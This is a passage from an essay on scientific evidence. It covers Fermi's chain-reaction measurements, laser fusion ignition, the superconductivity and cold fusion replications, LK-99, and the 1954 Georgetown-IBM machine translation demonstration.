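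Fermi and Szilard then nearly persuaded themselves that they had the whole answer. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do, so a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. Fermi and Szilard tried water, and found that the uranium in their tank gave out more neutrons than it absorbed. Another physicist, George Placzek, pointed out that water absorbs neutrons too, so the number they had measured was not k, even though it was greater than one. Using less water would not help, because the neutrons would then slow down less quickly and uranium-238 would capture more of them on the way.

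Szilard turned to graphite, a form of carbon, and by July 1939 his calculations made it look promising. Fermi was less optimistic. They still disagreed in 1940, when Szilard concluded from a new paper by Joliot that water came so close to sustaining a chain reaction that graphite would succeed. Fermi answered "Not much" when Szilard asked what he thought of the paper.

### A pound or two of uranium-235

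Another approach was to remove the uranium-238. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham in England, worked out what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. The lump would need no moderator, since fast neutrons could carry the reaction, and it would lose neutrons mainly through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At a certain mass, called the critical mass, k reaches one.

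Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams, whereas earlier estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tons. In their memorandum to the British government, they wrote that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite, and suggested making it in two halves that springs would pull together. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that the bomb was feasible, and its report helped move the Americans from research towards a full-scale programme.

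The figure of 600 grams was too low by a factor of about eighty, because Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. A bare sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms. Their conclusion still held because a determined government could, with enormous effort, produce either amount. That was not obvious at the time, since the two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than one percent, which makes them hard to separate. In December 1941 Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley reported, as a great success, that he could collect a millionth of a gram of enriched uranium-235 in an hour, a rate at which one kilogram would have taken more than 110,000 years.

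A reactor using natural uranium avoided the problem of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, but it left a tiny margin for error. It also offered another route to a bomb, because some of the uranium-238 would turn into plutonium, a new element that splits as uranium-235 does.

### Three uncertain factors

For a large block of uranium and moderator, k is roughly the product of three quantities:

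k = η × f × p

Here η (eta) is the number of neutrons that uranium gives out for each slow neutron it absorbs, f is the share of slow neutrons absorbed by the uranium rather than by the moderator or impurities, and p is the share of neutrons that slow down without first being captured by uranium-238. With illustrative round figures of 1.35 for η, 0.90 for f and 0.88 for p, k = 1.35 × 0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 1.07, and the reactor works. If impurities in the graphite lower f to 0.80, k falls to 0.95 and the reactor does not work.

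In a 1954 talk, Fermi admitted how poor the early measurements had been. Each factor was uncertain by about 20 percent. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the error in k was about 35 percent, and a result of 0.9 could have meant anything from 0.6 to 1.2. The best value that natural uranium and graphite can reach is about 1.1. Although nature fixed the threshold, measurements this crude left room for wishful thinking. Fermi noticed that optimists tended to get high values, and pessimists, among whom he counted himself, got low ones.

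The most urgent unknown was how many neutrons graphite absorbed. In the spring of 1940 Columbia received $6,000 that a government committee had promised the previous October, and Fermi's group bought graphite and stacked it in a column taller than he was. They put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how far up the neutrons spread. The neutrons spread far, which meant the graphite absorbed few of them. That August George Pegram, the head of the physics department, said a chain reaction was "not definitely proven" but was "still further from being definitely disproven".

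Szilard wanted to keep the graphite figure secret. Fermi thought this absurd and lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side, and they did not publish the figure.

### The German graphite

Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimental physicists, measured the same property in Heidelberg in January 1941. His graphite appeared to absorb about twice as many neutrons as pure graphite does, which made a graphite reactor look unworkable. The usual explanation is boron, a common impurity in industrial graphite. A boron atom is about 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to capture a slow neutron, so five boron atoms in every million would double the absorption. Szilard knew about this risk and had pressed American manufacturers for purer material. Some physicists have instead blamed nitrogen from air trapped between Bothe's blocks.

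The German project chose heavy water as its moderator. Heavy water works very well, but the only large supply came from a plant in Norway. Saboteurs and bombers attacked the plant, and the Germans never had enough heavy water. Their last reactor, in the spring of 1945, did not achieve a chain reaction.

This was a false negative. Bothe had the right threshold and a sound method, but he tested impure graphite and took the result to apply to graphite in general. It is less certain how much the error mattered. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, identified the impurities and told the army, and some historians think that officials then rejected graphite because purifying it looked too expensive. In that case, the error only strengthened a decision they might have made anyway. Replication would normally have exposed the mistake within months, as it had settled the neutron question in 1939,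 but the American figure that would have corrected it was kept secret at Columbia. Szilard had insisted on this secrecy, and it probably harmed the German project.

### From 0.87 to 1.0006

Since measuring the three factors separately gave poor answers, Fermi looked for a way to measure their product directly. Starting in July 1941, his group built "exponential piles", which were stacks of graphite bricks with evenly spaced lumps of uranium oxide inside. Using lumps allowed neutrons to slow down in the graphite between them, which made the neutrons less likely to meet uranium-238 at the speeds at which uranium-238 captures them most strongly. The first stack was a cube about eight feet on each side, with seven tons of uranium oxide in iron cans. Fermi recalled, in a passage reproduced by Columbia University, that the physicists hired members of the college football team to carry the heavy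 packs.

The stack was too small to sustain a reaction, because too many neutrons leaked out. But the experimenters could put a neutron source near the bottom, compare the readings with those from plain graphite, and calculate what k would be in an infinitely large stack of the same design. In the autumn of 1941 Fermi reported a value of about 0.87. Smyth wrote that everyone agreed purer materials and better spacing would raise k, but "none could say with certainty" that it would pass one. Smyth judged that by the end of the year physicists understood the theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction almost completely, and that only the constants and the engineering remained uncertain.

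The United States entered the war that December, and the work moved to Chicago over the following months. Most of the progress of 1942 came from chemistry. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) wrote that getting graphite and uranium pure enough was probably the greatest single difficulty. The calculated k for a very large pile passed one for the first time in the summer. Later test stacks gave values of 1.03 and 1.04 for uranium oxide with two grades of graphite, and 1.07 with uranium metal.

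This result was decisive for the people who knew these figures. If k is 1.04 in an endless pile, a finite pile will work if it is big enough, and the builders only need more of the same bricks. So they committed money before seeing a demonstration. According to OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, arrangements for full-size reactors to produce plutonium were already under way, and an article from the IAEA, the United Nations' atomic energy agency, adds that the Army was negotiating contracts and had acquired land. The war had also lowered the standard of evidence, because officials who feared a German bomb had reason to build on a good chance of success rather than wait for certainty.

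The full-size test was Chicago Pile-1, which Fermi's team built in a squash court under the stands of a football ground. They could follow its approach to the threshold day by day. Suppose a source releases one neutron into a pile with k below one. That neutron leads to k more, those to k² more, and so on, and the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

One starting neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The neutron count rises so steeply as k nears one that the exact point is hard to see on a graph, but a suitable inverse of the count falls steadily towards zero. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. They plotted the inverse against the number of layers, extended the line to zero, and read off the layer at which the reaction would sustain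 itself. The pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate required, so they added one more layer and left the top of the planned sphere flat.

Fermi's pile became self-sustaining at 3:42 p.m. on 2 December 1942 and produced at most half a watt. Its k was only 1.0006 because the team had stopped building soon after the pile became large enough to sustain a reaction. The lattices had a k of 1.03 or more before accounting for neutron leakage. Keeping k just above one also made the pile easy to control. A small percentage of the neutrons from fission emerge after a delay, so with a rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, the power took about four hours to double.

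The run confirmed that measurements on small stacks could predict the behaviour of a large pile, and that people could control such a pile. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, later called it the most important single scientific event in the development of atomic power. But Fermi's team learned much less from the run than from the measurements of the previous summer. Outsiders would have learned far more from it, but the project was secret.

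Large reactors needed cooling, shielding and a great deal of money, but no higher k. Ten days after the first run, Fermi's team raised the power to 200 watts and stopped there only because of the radiation to people nearby. The first large production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started in September 1944 with a planned output of 250 million watts. Within hours it began to shut down because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing so many neutrons that k had dropped below one. The engineers had left room for extra uranium, and adding it solved the problem.

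### Laser fusion and the choice of threshold

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can. The can gives off X-rays, which crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel until the nuclei fuse. The aim was a target gain above one, meaning more energy from fusion than the laser delivers to the target. This definition of ignition was in place long before anyone could meet it. Osolin (2024), in *LLNL's Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters*, traces it to a National Academy of Sciences review of 1997, while Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) dates it to 2007.

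The theory was less accurate than it had been for the pile. Livermore's director told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who proposed the method in the 1960s, had predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, but it took two million. The facility missed its target date of 2012, and in 2016 the government agency funding it doubted it would ever succeed.

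On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. A fixed threshold mattered here, because the same shot looks quite different depending on what one divides by:

- energy that reached the capsule, about 0.25 megajoules: a gain of about 13
- laser energy that reached the target, 2.05 megajoules: a gain of about 1.5
- electricity drawn from the grid, about 300 megajoules: a gain of about 0.01

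The physics changes when k passes one, but not when target gain does. The closer equivalent in fusion is the Lawson criterion, the point at which fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses heat. According to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), the facility first met this criterion in August 2021, in a shot with a target gain of only 0.7. Specialists therefore had good reason to change their minds sixteen months before the public announcement. However, the shots in the following months were disappointing, according to FYI, a science policy news service. Livermore's researchers traced the trouble to flaws in the capsules, which let capsule material mix into the fuel, and overcame it with a thicker shell and a more energetic laser pulse.

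The result held up afterwards. *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the facility passed a target gain of one three more times in 2023, and that a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory has also achieved ignition there. The Los Alamos team used the same laser, so this was not a replication with independent equipment, but nobody seriously doubts the effect in the way physicists came to doubt cold fusion. The record dates from 7 April 2025, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) gives it as 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13. An earlier shot with the same target design produced 5 megajoules, and the laboratory attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. The yield still depends heavily on details that are hard to control.

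A power plant has to pass a different threshold. It must turn the heat into electricity, power its own laser, and have some left to sell, so at the very least

target gain × laser efficiency × generating efficiency > 1

The facility's laser turns about 0.7 percent of its electricity into light on the target. If a plant converted 40 percent of its heat into electricity, which is typical for a power station, it would need a target gain of about 370 just to run that laser. With a 10 percent efficient laser, it would need a gain of 25. This is roughly why *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024) puts the gain required for fusion energy at 30 to 100. The physicists who reported the 2022 shot said that it was not a net energy gain in any practical sense, and that they had designed the laser for research, not efficiency.

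Even with a high enough gain, most of the engineering would remain. The record shot released about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, less than a dollar's worth of electricity at household prices, and destroyed its precisely made target. A plant would have to repeat this several times a second, with targets costing a few cents each, and breed its own tritium. The present machine has trouble with much lighter use. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reported that damage to the optics had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. An upgrade planned for 2032 should give yields above 30 megajoules from 2.6 megajoules of laser light, a target gain of about 12.

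## Superconductors and cold fusion: what replication decides

Fermi's group knew what value of k they needed before they built the pile. Most startling experimental claims come without such an agreed number, so other scientists test them by repeating the experiment. The claims of high-temperature superconductivity in 1986 and cold fusion in 1989 contradicted what nearly every specialist expected, and laboratories around the world tried to reproduce them with cheap materials. Physicists accepted the superconductivity claim within about a year and had mostly rejected cold fusion by the end of 1989.

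### A ceramic without resistance

A superconductor is a material that carries electric current with no resistance below a certain critical temperature. It also pushes magnetic fields out of its interior (the Meissner effect). From 1973 the record critical temperature was 23.3 kelvin (K), or 23.3 degrees above absolute zero (−273 °C), in a compound of niobium and germanium.

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, looked for better superconductors among metal oxides, many of which are insulators. Their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-type oxides* (Bednorz and Müller, 1987), describes more than two years of failure with compounds of nickel. Then, in late 1985, Bednorz read a French article about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper being studied as a catalyst. He made samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and a long holiday delayed the measurements.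 In January 1986 the resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by changing the composition and heat treatment.

Bednorz and Müller knew that many earlier reports of high critical temperatures could not be reproduced, so they looked for another cause of the drop in resistance. When they increased the current, the drop began at a lower temperature. Scattered superconducting grains would behave this way, and an ordinary change from one metallic state to another became an unlikely explanation. They still had no instrument for measuring the Meissner effect, so they called their paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System". When their magnetometer was ready in September, they first tested it on lead, a known superconductor, to check its readings. The samples whose resistance dropped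 also began to expel magnetic fields, at slightly lower temperatures.

Even so, their first audiences were sceptical. At the end of November 1986 the two men learned from a Japanese newspaper that Professor Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo had confirmed the result. Paul Chu at the University of Houston wrote in a letter that he was convinced too. Chu then raised the material's critical temperature to almost 50 K by squeezing it. Early in 1987 he and his collaborators replaced the lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom, and reached 92 K. Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 K, so anyone with a flask of it could now demonstrate the Meissner effect.

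Dozens of groups repeated the yttrium experiment, and it took a few days to isolate the compound responsible. According to Université Paris-Saclay, physicists nicknamed one of the conferences that followed "the Woodstock of physics". Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in 1987, less than two years after they first observed a drop in resistance.

Physicists believed in the new superconductors because they could make them, and they did not need an explanation of the effect first. The compound that Bednorz had meant to make did not superconduct, and the effect came from another compound that had formed alongside it. In their lecture, Bednorz and Müller reported conflicting evidence about what binds the electrons into the pairs that carry the current.

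### A jar of heavy water

On 23 March 1989 the University of Utah announced that the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Their glass cell held a palladium electrode and a platinum one in heavy water, in which deuterium takes the place of ordinary hydrogen. An electric current split the water, and the palladium absorbed deuterium. Pons and Fleischmann reported that the cells gave out between 5 and 111 percent more heat than the current could account for. According to Physics Today, the excess in one trial stayed above 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for more than 120 hours. They argued that no chemical reaction could release so much energy, so deuterium nuclei had to be fusing inside the metal.

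Nuclei repel each other, so fusion normally needs the heat of a star or something like Livermore's lasers. The US Department of Energy convened a panel to examine the claim. Its report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), explains why packing deuterium into palladium should not help. The deuterium atoms in the metal sit about 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as the two atoms in a molecule of deuterium gas, which does not fuse.

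The greater difficulty was the missing neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the reactions produce a neutron, and nearly all the others produce tritium and a proton. The two kinds release 3.65 million electronvolts on average, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of fusion heat requires

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second

and therefore almost a trillion neutrons per second. Anyone who worked beside such a cell for a day without shielding would have died. Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billionth of the neutrons that their heat implied. To believe them, a physicist had to accept that fusion could happen in cold palladium and also that it left almost none of its usual products.

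At Caltech, two postdoctoral researchers began a replication as a lark the morning after the announcement. According to Caltech, the effort grew to about 20 people and took over a nuclear astrophysics facility for months. They prepared the palladium in various ways, and *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989) reports no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory where Fleischmann was a consultant, ran 11 cells for up to 33 days and found no evidence of fusion.

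*Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1989) shows that, if the Utah figures were right, cells like those at MIT should have produced at least 1.1 watts of extra heat and about 26,000 neutrons per second. Even the MIT group's hastily built first apparatus could detect 0.3 watts, and 19 neutrons per second from the nearest cell, but they saw neither heat nor neutrons at these levels. A more sensitive pair of matched cells, run for ten days, also showed neither. Members of the group had already criticised the gamma-ray evidence from Utah. Fleischmann withdrew it, then put it forward again at a different energy, but could not name a nuclear process that matched it.

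Measuring the heat was harder than it looked. In an open cell, the deuterium and oxygen bubble away and carry off chemical energy at a rate of 1.527 volts times the current. A cell running at 4 volts and 1 ampere takes in 4 watts, of which the gases carry off 1.53 and the remaining 2.47 should appear as heat. If a third of the gas recombines unnoticed inside the cell, it releases 0.51 watts, and the experimenter records "excess heat" equal to about 13 percent of the input power. In most of the positive experiments, the claimed excess was well below the correction for escaping gas. A closed cell avoids this problem by deliberately recombining all the gas, and most experimenters who used one with strict recombination found no excess.

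Some early confirmations soon failed. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, then discovered that their detector was responding to heat. On 11 April a Texas A&M group announced excess energy of 20 to 80 percent, but it retracted the result on 19 June, during a visit by members of the panel. Other groups, including two more at Texas A&M, stood by their results.

The panel's report in November listed five groups with excess heat in published or submitted papers and thirteen without. Among unpublished reports, eleven found excess heat and thirteen did not. The panel found the evidence for a nuclear process unpersuasive and recommended against any special funding, but it supported modest, carefully focused experiments. It also conceded that it could not explain some sudden bursts of heat.

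### The same start, different second months

Both claims were tested so often and so quickly because their recipes were simple. A cold fusion cell, a jar with two electrodes, is at least as easy to set up as a furnace full of oxides, so simplicity does not explain why the verdicts differed. They differed because the oxide recipe worked for people who had never met its inventors. When a laboratory that had reported excess heat gave its cells or materials to another, the second laboratory usually could not confirm the effect. Panel members visited several of the laboratories with positive results and saw no cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

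The superconductors also had two signatures that researchers could measure with separate instruments: a drop in resistance and the expulsion of a magnetic field. A loose wire or a change in crystal structure might imitate the first, but is unlikely to produce the second in the same sample at nearly the same temperature. For cold fusion, the equivalent signatures would have been heat and fusion products, which occur in a fixed ratio according to known physics. Some laboratories reported heat and others reported tritium or a few neutrons, but none found heat and products in matching amounts. The panel complained that most experimenters who reported heat had not monitored the same cell for products at the same time.

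A real effect usually grows as people learn to control it. In superconductors, the critical temperature rose from 35 K to 92 K in little more than a year, and each increase made the effect easier for other laboratories to see. In cold fusion, measurements with better neutron counters showed that any fusion was occurring at a rate well below the levels first reported. When better measurements shrink an effect like this, the original signal was usually background or error, although a real effect can also be weak and hard to control.

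### Counting confirmations

Bayes's rule shows how much each replication should change someone's mind. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a physicist gives a surprising claim a 5 percent chance of being true. If the effect is real, a competent laboratory has an 80 percent chance of seeing it. If it isn't, a laboratory still has a 10 percent chance of reporting it through error. The calculation is easiest in odds, which start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

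- Each success multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Three successes give 8³ ÷ 19 ≈ 26.9, a probability of about 96 percent.
- Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22. Five failures after those three successes give 26.9 × 0.22⁵ ≈ 0.0146, or about 1.4 percent.

A physicist who counted only the confirmations in the newspapers of April 1989 could reasonably have gone from doubting cold fusion to being nearly certain of it, and by the summer to doubting it more than before. The physicist should also have remembered that laboratories announce successes sooner than failures.

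The multiplication assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the three successful ones all used open cells and ignored recombination, so that if one was wrong, all were. Their three results then count as only one, which gives odds of 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30 percent instead of 96. This was a real danger in 1989, because all five groups with published excess heat relied on similar kinds of heat measurement, and at least four of them used open cells.

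Failures can share a mistake too. If all five unsuccessful laboratories used palladium that could never have worked, their results also count as one, and the final probability is about 86 percent rather than 1.4 percent. This was more or less the believers' position. The same eight reports can therefore strongly support opposite conclusions, depending on which of them someone regards as independent, and counting laboratories doesn't show which ones are.

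Believers also argued that the effect was real but appeared only some of the time. Excusing the failures this way also removes most of the support from the successes. Suppose a laboratory would see the effect only 20 percent of the time even if it were real. Each failure then multiplies the odds by 0.89, and each success only doubles them. Three successes and no failures would raise the probability from 5 percent to just 30, and five failures would then bring it down to 19.

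### Whose experiment was done badly?

Cold fusion is nearly a pure case of what Collins calls the experimenter's regress, in which researchers need a good experiment to find the correct result but need the correct result to tell whether an experiment is good. Its defenders said that the unsuccessful laboratories had used the wrong palladium, too little current or too little time. The Energy Research Advisory Board recognised the problem and wrote that any good experiment that found nothing could be "discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons".

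Physicists got out of it partly by calibration. The MIT group put a known amount of electrical heat into its cells and checked the thermometer. It also placed a source that emitted a known 1.5 million neutrons per second where the cells would stand, and checked the counter. These tests are like the artificial pulses that Weber's critics fed into their bars, but the match between test and reality is closer here, because a watt is the same whether it comes from a resistor or from fusion. (Richard Garwin, who had helped to end the dispute over Weber, sat on the cold fusion panel.)

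Calibration shows that a laboratory would have noticed the heat if there had been any, but not that it had prepared the palladium properly. The panel therefore checked the explanations offered for the failures against the successful laboratories' own reports, and found no condition that separated the two groups. Some successful laboratories had found excess heat at currents of 8 to 64 milliamperes per square centimetre, and unsuccessful ones had used far more. Some had found it within hours, with electrodes about the same size as those in the unsuccessful laboratories. Both groups had bought palladium in various forms from various suppliers.

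The panel's best argument held regardless of who was competent. Even if the heat measured in Utah was real, the panel could ask where the neutrons, tritium or helium had gone. Defenders could reply only that an unknown kind of fusion released its energy straight into the metal, but the panel pointed out that this would not explain the missing helium and tritium.

The rejection of the claim made in March 1989 was therefore fair, but its defenders have one serious technical point. New Energy Times' *Analysis of 1989 Experiments That Allegedly Disproved "Cold Fusion"* collects later papers that allege errors in the Caltech, MIT and Harwell work. Michael McKubre's group at SRI International also reported in the 1990s that excess heat appeared only when the amount of deuterium in the palladium was above a threshold. The MIT electrodes averaged about 0.75 deuterium atoms for every palladium atom,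 which the MIT group thought was close to the maximum. If McKubre was right and his threshold is higher than that, some of the well-known failed replications shared a flaw and deserve less weight. But an effect that needs extreme loading is different from the one claimed in 1989, which a University of Utah vice president called "easy to carry out once you know how".

### The case reopened

The field's later treatment of cold fusion is harder to defend. The panel had favoured modest research, yet scientists who wanted to protect their careers avoided the subject. The Department of Energy reviewed it again in 2004, at the request of researchers who had kept working on it, and Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) reported that the claims were no more convincing than they had been 15 years earlier.

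Google then paid for a more thorough attempt at several North American institutions. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues reported no evidence of the effect but thought the original verdict might have been premature. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, their reason was that very highly loaded palladium does not stay stable long enough for reliable measurements. They considered continued scepticism justified but the question still open.

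Some of the same researchers went on to study deuterium inside metals, starting from an undisputed kind of fusion. When an accelerator fires deuterium ions into palladium that already holds deuterium, a few of the nuclei fuse. Curtis Berlinguette's group built a bench-top machine that does this on one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell loads more deuterium from the other. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) reported that the electrochemical loading raised the fusion rate by an average of 15 percent. One volt loaded the metal as effectively as 800 atmospheres of pressure. The machine produces about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia.

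Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, used much slower ions, for which theory predicts almost no fusion. Below about 2,000 electronvolts, the yield stopped falling in both palladium and titanium, and at the lowest energies it was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei. They do not yet know why, and a result this strange needs to be repeated by other groups. When they ran the electrochemical cell with the ion beam switched off, which is nearly the 1989 experiment, the fusion signal fell to the background level.

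The science writer Philip Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, considered Berlinguette's team vindicated by the 2025 result. They were right that hydrogen in palladium deserved study, and physicists could probably have learned some of this decades earlier if the topic had been respectable. Neither result supports Pons and Fleischmann's claim, because both depended on a beam and came nowhere near producing useful heat.

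### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team reported a superconductor that worked at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K, hotter than boiling water. The material, called LK-99, was a lead phosphate mineral with some of the lead replaced by copper, and other laboratories could make it in a furnace from common ingredients. The evidence included a sharp drop in resistance, a magnetic transition near the same temperature, and a video of a fragment partly floating above a magnet. As reported, LK-99 had both signatures that had convinced physicists in 1986.

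Laboratories began trying the recipe at once, and none confirmed superconductivity. Seventeen days after the announcement, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) in Beijing offered an explanation for the apparent superconductivity in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S*. The recipe combines a lead sulphate with copper phosphide, and some of the copper and sulphur form copper sulphide, which remains in the sample as an impurity. The group measured pure copper sulphide and found that its crystal structure changes near 385 K. As it cooled by about four degrees, its resistivity fell from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres, which is easy to mistake for zero on a graph that also shows much larger values. The change also happened at different temperatures during warming and cooling, which does not happen in a true superconducting transition, and the group suggested that the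 Korean team check its samples for this.

Paul Chu's laboratory in Houston, which had helped to confirm the discovery of 1986, then did the most complete study. Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, reproduced every electrical and magnetic oddity that the Korean team had reported, though not the levitation. Replicating the measurements refuted the claim of superconductivity, because the same oddities appeared in pure copper sulphide. A sample made by another route, with no copper sulphide in it, showed none of them and barely conducted electricity. In the video, the heavy end of the fragment stays on the magnet, whereas a freely floating superconductor would lift off completely. The reported magnetic response was also stronger than a perfect superconductor can produce.

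Several theorists had meanwhile published calculations that seemed to favour superconductivity in LK-99, so a plausible mechanism did little to prevent error. The impurity was a much better explanation, because experimenters could use it to make the effect appear and disappear. Another group washed out the copper sulphide with ammonia solution and was left with a semiconductor. No one in 1989 could switch the excess heat on and off in this way, or trace all of it to a known mistake, which is partly why cold fusion still has defenders.

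## Machine translation in 1954 and driverless cars in 2005: what a demonstration leaves out

Cold fusion lost its support when other laboratories could not repeat it. Anyone with the same computer and punched cards could easily have repeated the first public demonstration of machine translation, but they would have learned almost nothing about whether a computer could translate a page of Russian that nobody had prepared for it.

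On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences on to cards and fed them into an IBM 701 computer. Within seconds a printer typed out English translations. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reported that the machine had translated more than sixty sentences and called the result "an unqualified success". The New York Times ran the story on its front page.

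### Six rules and 250 words

Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, began the project. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic and left thinking that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. His colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, wrote the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. Sheridan's programming was an achievement because hardly anyone had yet used a computer for anything but numbers.

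*The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by John Hutchins, is the fullest account of the 1954 demonstration. The dictionary had 250 entries, counting stems and endings separately, and contained only what the chosen sentences needed. Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry that followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes". About a dozen covered politics, law and other general subjects, and the newspapers mostly quoted those. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had a second clause.

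Each entry had at most two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code determined which rule the program applied, and the other two were cues for the rules of neighbouring entries. Rule 6 printed the first equivalent. Rule 1 could swap two words. Rules 2 and 5 chose an equivalent based on what followed, and rule 4 based on what came before. Rule 3 mostly handled case endings, which often correspond to English prepositions. It either put a preposition in front of the word or printed nothing.

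The sentence that reporters liked best defines the magnitude of an angle, which in the program's English "is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius":

| Russian | Equivalents | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Rule 6 | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Rule 2 finds cue 222 on the ending that follows and takes the second | angle |
| -a | of / nothing | Rule 3 finds no cue 23 before it, takes the first and moves it forward | of angle |
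| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Rule 6 | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Rule 5 finds cue 25 on the next word's ending and takes the second | the relation |
| -yem | by / nothing | Rule 3, as for -a | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of / nothing | Rule 6, then rule 3 | of length |
| dug-, -yi | arc; of / nothing | Rule 6, then rule 3 | of arc |
| k | to / for | Rule 2 finds cue 221 on the next stem and takes the first | to |
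| radyius- | radius | Rule 6 | radius |
| -u | to / nothing | Rule 3 finds cue 23 on k and takes the second | nothing |

Some of the codes reflect sound grammar. *Ugla* means "of an angle" and *uglya* means "of coal", so the ending settles which word is meant. Other codes worked only because Garvin knew in advance which sentences the program would translate. The verb *yavlyayetsya* had two equivalents, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by a number on the word before. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the number for "appears", because one sentence had Vladimir appearing for work late in the morning, and gave "law" and "understanding" the number for "constitutes". A Russian sentence meaning that Vladimir is an important factor would therefore have come out as "Vladimir appears an important factor", even though every word of it was in the dictionary.

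### The forecasts and the money

Dostert said it was "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. He admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, but predicted working translation in important fields in "five, perhaps three years". He also called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation". That comparison was too generous, because the Wright brothers flew in ordinary air, while the demonstration used sentences chosen to suit the machine.

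Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or 200 words per rule. That was nearly five times the ratio in the demonstration, where six rules covered 250 entries, or about 42 each. But according to IBM, he and Garvin had picked those six because they had a broader effect than any others they had studied, so the later rules should have covered fewer words each.

The demonstration raised money, which Hutchins thinks was probably Dostert's more important aim. The Central Intelligence Agency, through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. More than twenty researchers joined the project, examined the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them. A Moscow group that started work after news of the New York demonstration had a small system by 1956, with 952 English words. Its dictionary recorded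 whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, so the group could extend it to new subjects.

### A test that would have taken eleven minutes

Other researchers thought the demonstration premature, and some later critics judged it more harshly. But the program ran and produced the translations by applying its rules. Garvin maintained in 1967 that it could translate any sentence that fit its narrow specifications, if the dictionary had the right entries. Hutchins accepts this claim for other chemistry sentences with the same patterns, but not for the general sentences, whose codes Garvin had written specifically for the demonstration.

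The demonstration was flawed because the same people chose the sentences, the dictionary and the rules together. With up to three codes on each of 250 entries, they could adjust several hundred numbers until some sixty sentences came out right. Their success showed that the codes fitted those sentences, but gave no reason to expect good English translations of sentences that Dostert and Garvin had not seen.

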